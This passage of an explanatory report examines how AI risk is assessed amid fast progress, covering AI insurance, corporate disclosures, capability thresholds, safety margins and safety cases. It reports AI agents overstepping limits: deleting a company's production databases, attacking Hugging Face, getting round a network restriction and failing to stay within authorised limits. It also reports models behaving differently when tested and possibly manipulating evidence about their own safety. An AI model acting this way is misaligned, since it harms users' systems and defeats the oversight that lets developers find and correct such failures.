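A correlation of 0.01 makes the yearly cost ten times as variable. In the last row, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year. An insurer in that position must hold far more capital for the same premiums or refuse the business. This problem does not depend on how fast AI improves, because customers who share a model could all suffer the same failure at once even if progress stopped today.

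Insurers also lack experience of AI claims. No leading case has yet established how courts will interpret the new exclusions. Some insurers make up for the lack of claims data by testing the AI on simulated tasks and basing the price on how often it makes mistakes.

However, a test can't settle what the policy covers. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. Cyber policies are usually written for losses caused by an intruder, and there was none here, so a loss like this might not be covered. Insurers could close that gap by changing the wording, no matter how fast AI was changing.

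Insurers did something similar with cyberattacks, moving from silent coverage to exclusions and then to dedicated policies, according to the law firm Fenwick. The broker Marsh is trying to prevent exclusions for AI and says it will advise clients to switch insurers if theirs excludes it. But some of the new AI policies exclude failures that hit many customers at once. If these policies become standard, insurers will cover ordinary mistakes but not the largest losses.

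### What companies tell shareholders

Most large American companies now warn their shareholders about AI. The share of S&P 500 companies that listed it as a material risk in their annual filings rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% by August 2025, according to *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) by The Conference Board, a business research group. The group's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* reports that the share had reached 83% by December. In the August data, 38% of companies mentioned damage to their reputation and 20% mentioned cybersecurity, unchanged from 2024.

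These figures count the companies that mention a risk, and a company can mention one without having measured it. National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls the drafting of such warnings "inherently defensive". Evidence of oversight is much rarer. Morrison's *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations* (2026) reports that the shareholder advisory firm ISS examined more than 3,000 US companies and found only 245, about 8%, that disclosed any board oversight of AI. Most of the companies ISS examined are smaller than those in the S&P 500, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

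According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that AI might speed up its model development beyond its ability to develop and test safeguards. The company also admitted that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately. Anthropic amended the prospectus as its assessment changed. Had it relied on an annual filing, shareholders could have waited months for the new information.

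### Assessment designed for change

AI developers already use several methods intended for systems that keep changing, so risk assessors don't have to wait for losses or the end of the year.

A capability threshold is an if-then commitment. If a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, for example, the developer must have certain safeguards in place. The safeguards required depend on what the model can do, so the developer doesn't need to forecast growth. But a threshold protects only against dangerous abilities that someone has defined in advance and recognises when they appear.

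Developers can also review each new model instead of waiting for a fixed date. That catches jumps between models, but it misses changes in how people use an existing one, such as connecting it to a company's payment system.

Because safeguards take time to build, a developer needs a safety margin and must act before a model reaches the threshold. Suppose reviews come every $T$ months, safeguards take $L$ months to install and capability doubles every $D$ months. The developer should start work once a model is within a factor of $M$ of the threshold, where

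$$M = 2^{(T+L)/D}$$

With six months between reviews and three months to install safeguards, the margin $M$ is 2.4 if the doubling time is seven months and 4.8 if it is four. A developer who plans for a seven-month doubling time when the true figure is four months will use up the margin in about five months, before the next review. The formula assumes smooth growth, so it does not allow for a sudden jump.

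Anthropic's first safety policy included a sixfold margin in the scale of training. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that the tests in one area were not designed to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. At Ord's figure of twelvefold yearly growth in effective computation, even a well-measured sixfold margin would have lasted less than nine months.

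For harms that have never happened, experts can build a scenario model. They divide a possible catastrophe into steps, such as obtaining an AI model, planning an attack and getting past the defences, and estimate the chance of each. They can update the result whenever a test changes one of the estimates. However, errors in the estimates multiply. If a scenario has four steps and each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the result is uncertain by a factor of about 9 if the errors are independent and 81 if they all go in the same direction. The experts may also leave out the path that an actual disaster takes.

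A safety case is an argument, with evidence for every step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators have long required them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar structure. Its argument about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. When a new model arrives, assessors can check which claims it weakens instead of starting again.

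This saves time only if the evidence can be kept up to date. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that continuous updates could overload assessors with data, and that assessors lack common standards and reliable tools for revising a safety case's argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety cases should cover a system's whole life, because much existing work concentrates on deployment.

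AI can do some of the risk assessment, which might let assessment speed up along with research. Anthropic plans to use AI to search its development records for security threats and suspicious behaviour, and its August report includes a review by Claude. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also warns that advanced AI systems might manipulate the evidence about their own safety. People would have to check the results independently, which would use up some of the time saved.

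Evaluators who work inside a company, with access similar to an employee's, can learn about training plans and unreleased models before the public does. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators can notice a problem sooner than an outside auditor, but they can't stop a model unless someone gives them that power. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* explains that Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block internal training and use as well as commercial releases.

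### What happened when companies used thresholds

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, in September 2023. The July 2026 version is the ninth, and the fifth in less than five months.

In its explanation of the February rewrite, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with prompting stronger safeguards, including the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. But deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold was much harder than the company expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory studies give better evidence, but more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish.

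The timetable was also difficult to keep. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and said the delay had allowed better testing. It then extended the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushed work. With a seven-month doubling time, that change raises the growth between tests from 35% to 81%.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its commitment to keep its own models' risks acceptable regardless of what other developers did. It argued that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also thought one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. The research institute RAND considers full protection against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

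The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. The person who led the rewrite replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but worries that rivals will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

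Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows both the value of acting early and the difficulty of doing so. Under the July policy, the threshold is met if the company observes *or expects* progress at double the normal rate, plausibly due in large part to automation. If effective computation normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, which means 81-fold growth. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, because expected progress counts, Anthropic could declare the threshold met on 10 November even though a document dated the day before had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the company's newest released model did not meet it.

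If the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, as METR thought plausible, the declaration came almost four months late, about the time it takes for the time horizon to double by METR's latest estimate. In November Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

OpenAI's framework classifies dangerous abilities as High or, above that, Critical. In February 2026 the company treated a model as High for cyberattacks for the first time, as a precaution. By 1 September it had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Because of that rating, OpenAI restricted Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers when it began releasing the model two days later.

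Incidents led to bigger interruptions. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It stopped more work in September, after an agent got round a network restriction. In these cases, the company discovered that its safeguards were weak because they failed. At least once, testing found a problem before release. OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

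*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons not to trust such tests too much. Benchmark results alone can't reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, a problem the report calls an "evaluation gap" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*). Some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

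Policymakers therefore face what the report calls an evidence dilemma. As One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* describes it, they can act before the evidence is complete or wait for evidence that often arrives only after a technology has spread. Rapid AI development makes waiting riskier. The report also identifies other difficulties, including poor understanding of how models work and commercial incentives against transparency, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

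### Which failures come from speed

One way to separate the causes is to ask what would change if AI progressed half as fast. The answers in the table are rough judgements.

| Problem | Main cause | If progress were half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory studies finish after newer models come out | Speed | Results would stay current about twice as long |
| METR's hardest tasks are too easy for the best models | Speed and the cost of long tasks | METR would have more time to build new ones |
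| Biology tests can't show whether a threshold has been crossed | Weak science of testing | Some help, if researchers used the time well |
| Insurers have few AI claims to learn from | Missing data | Some help for common losses, little for rare disasters |
| Anthropic won't bind itself regardless of its rivals | Competition | Little help |
| Insurers can't cover thousands of linked claims | Shared suppliers | No help |
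| Outsiders can't check METR's evidence from Anthropic | Redaction | No help |

Speed is the main cause of only the first two problems, but it makes some of the others worse. A six-week delay is a large sacrifice for a company whose closest rivals are a few months behind. Fast progress also makes research secrets more valuable, and Anthropic gave commercial sensitivity as one of its reasons for redacting METR's report.

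Slower development would give assessors more time but not access. Disclosure rules could give them access however fast development moves. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* repeats a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's separate compliance framework contains no binding provisions on the internal use of its models. Outsiders are also least likely to notice problems with internal use on their own.

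An insurer can reduce its exposure to linked losses by limiting how many of its customers depend on the same model, but the customers it turns away must then find another insurer or go without cover. Some industry officials have asked the US government to provide a backstop for AI liabilities, which would transfer part of the largest losses to taxpayers.
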